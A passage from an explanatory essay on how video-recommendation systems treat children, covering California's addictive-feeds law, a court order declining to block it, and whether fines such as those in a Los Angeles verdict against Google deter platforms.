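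Preferring explicit answers over watch time should help a 15-year-old who says they are tired of diet videos, but it does much less for a four-year-old, who may tap a smiling face after a cruel cartoon. The guidelines' broader advice to reduce the risk of harmful recommendations matters more for small children, and it leaves each platform to decide how to estimate that risk.

California's law on "addictive feeds" bars platforms from giving minors recommendations based on their personal data without a parent's consent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to block the law in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Platforms could presumably still rank videos by raters' scores, which use no information about the viewer. If watch history is unavailable, these scores may have more influence on what children see, so faults in the rubric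 would matter more.

None of these laws works as a strict limit if breaking it is cheap. The $1.8 million awarded against Google in the Los Angeles verdict is trivial for a company of its size, though about 2,000 related lawsuits were pending at the time, and the same sum in each would total $3.6 billion. Britain can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Union up to 6%. But a company that expects to escape detection may still weigh the fine against growth like any other cost. To detect violations reliably, regulators need to know how often platforms recommend harmful videos to children, and can't rely only on what companies choose to publish.
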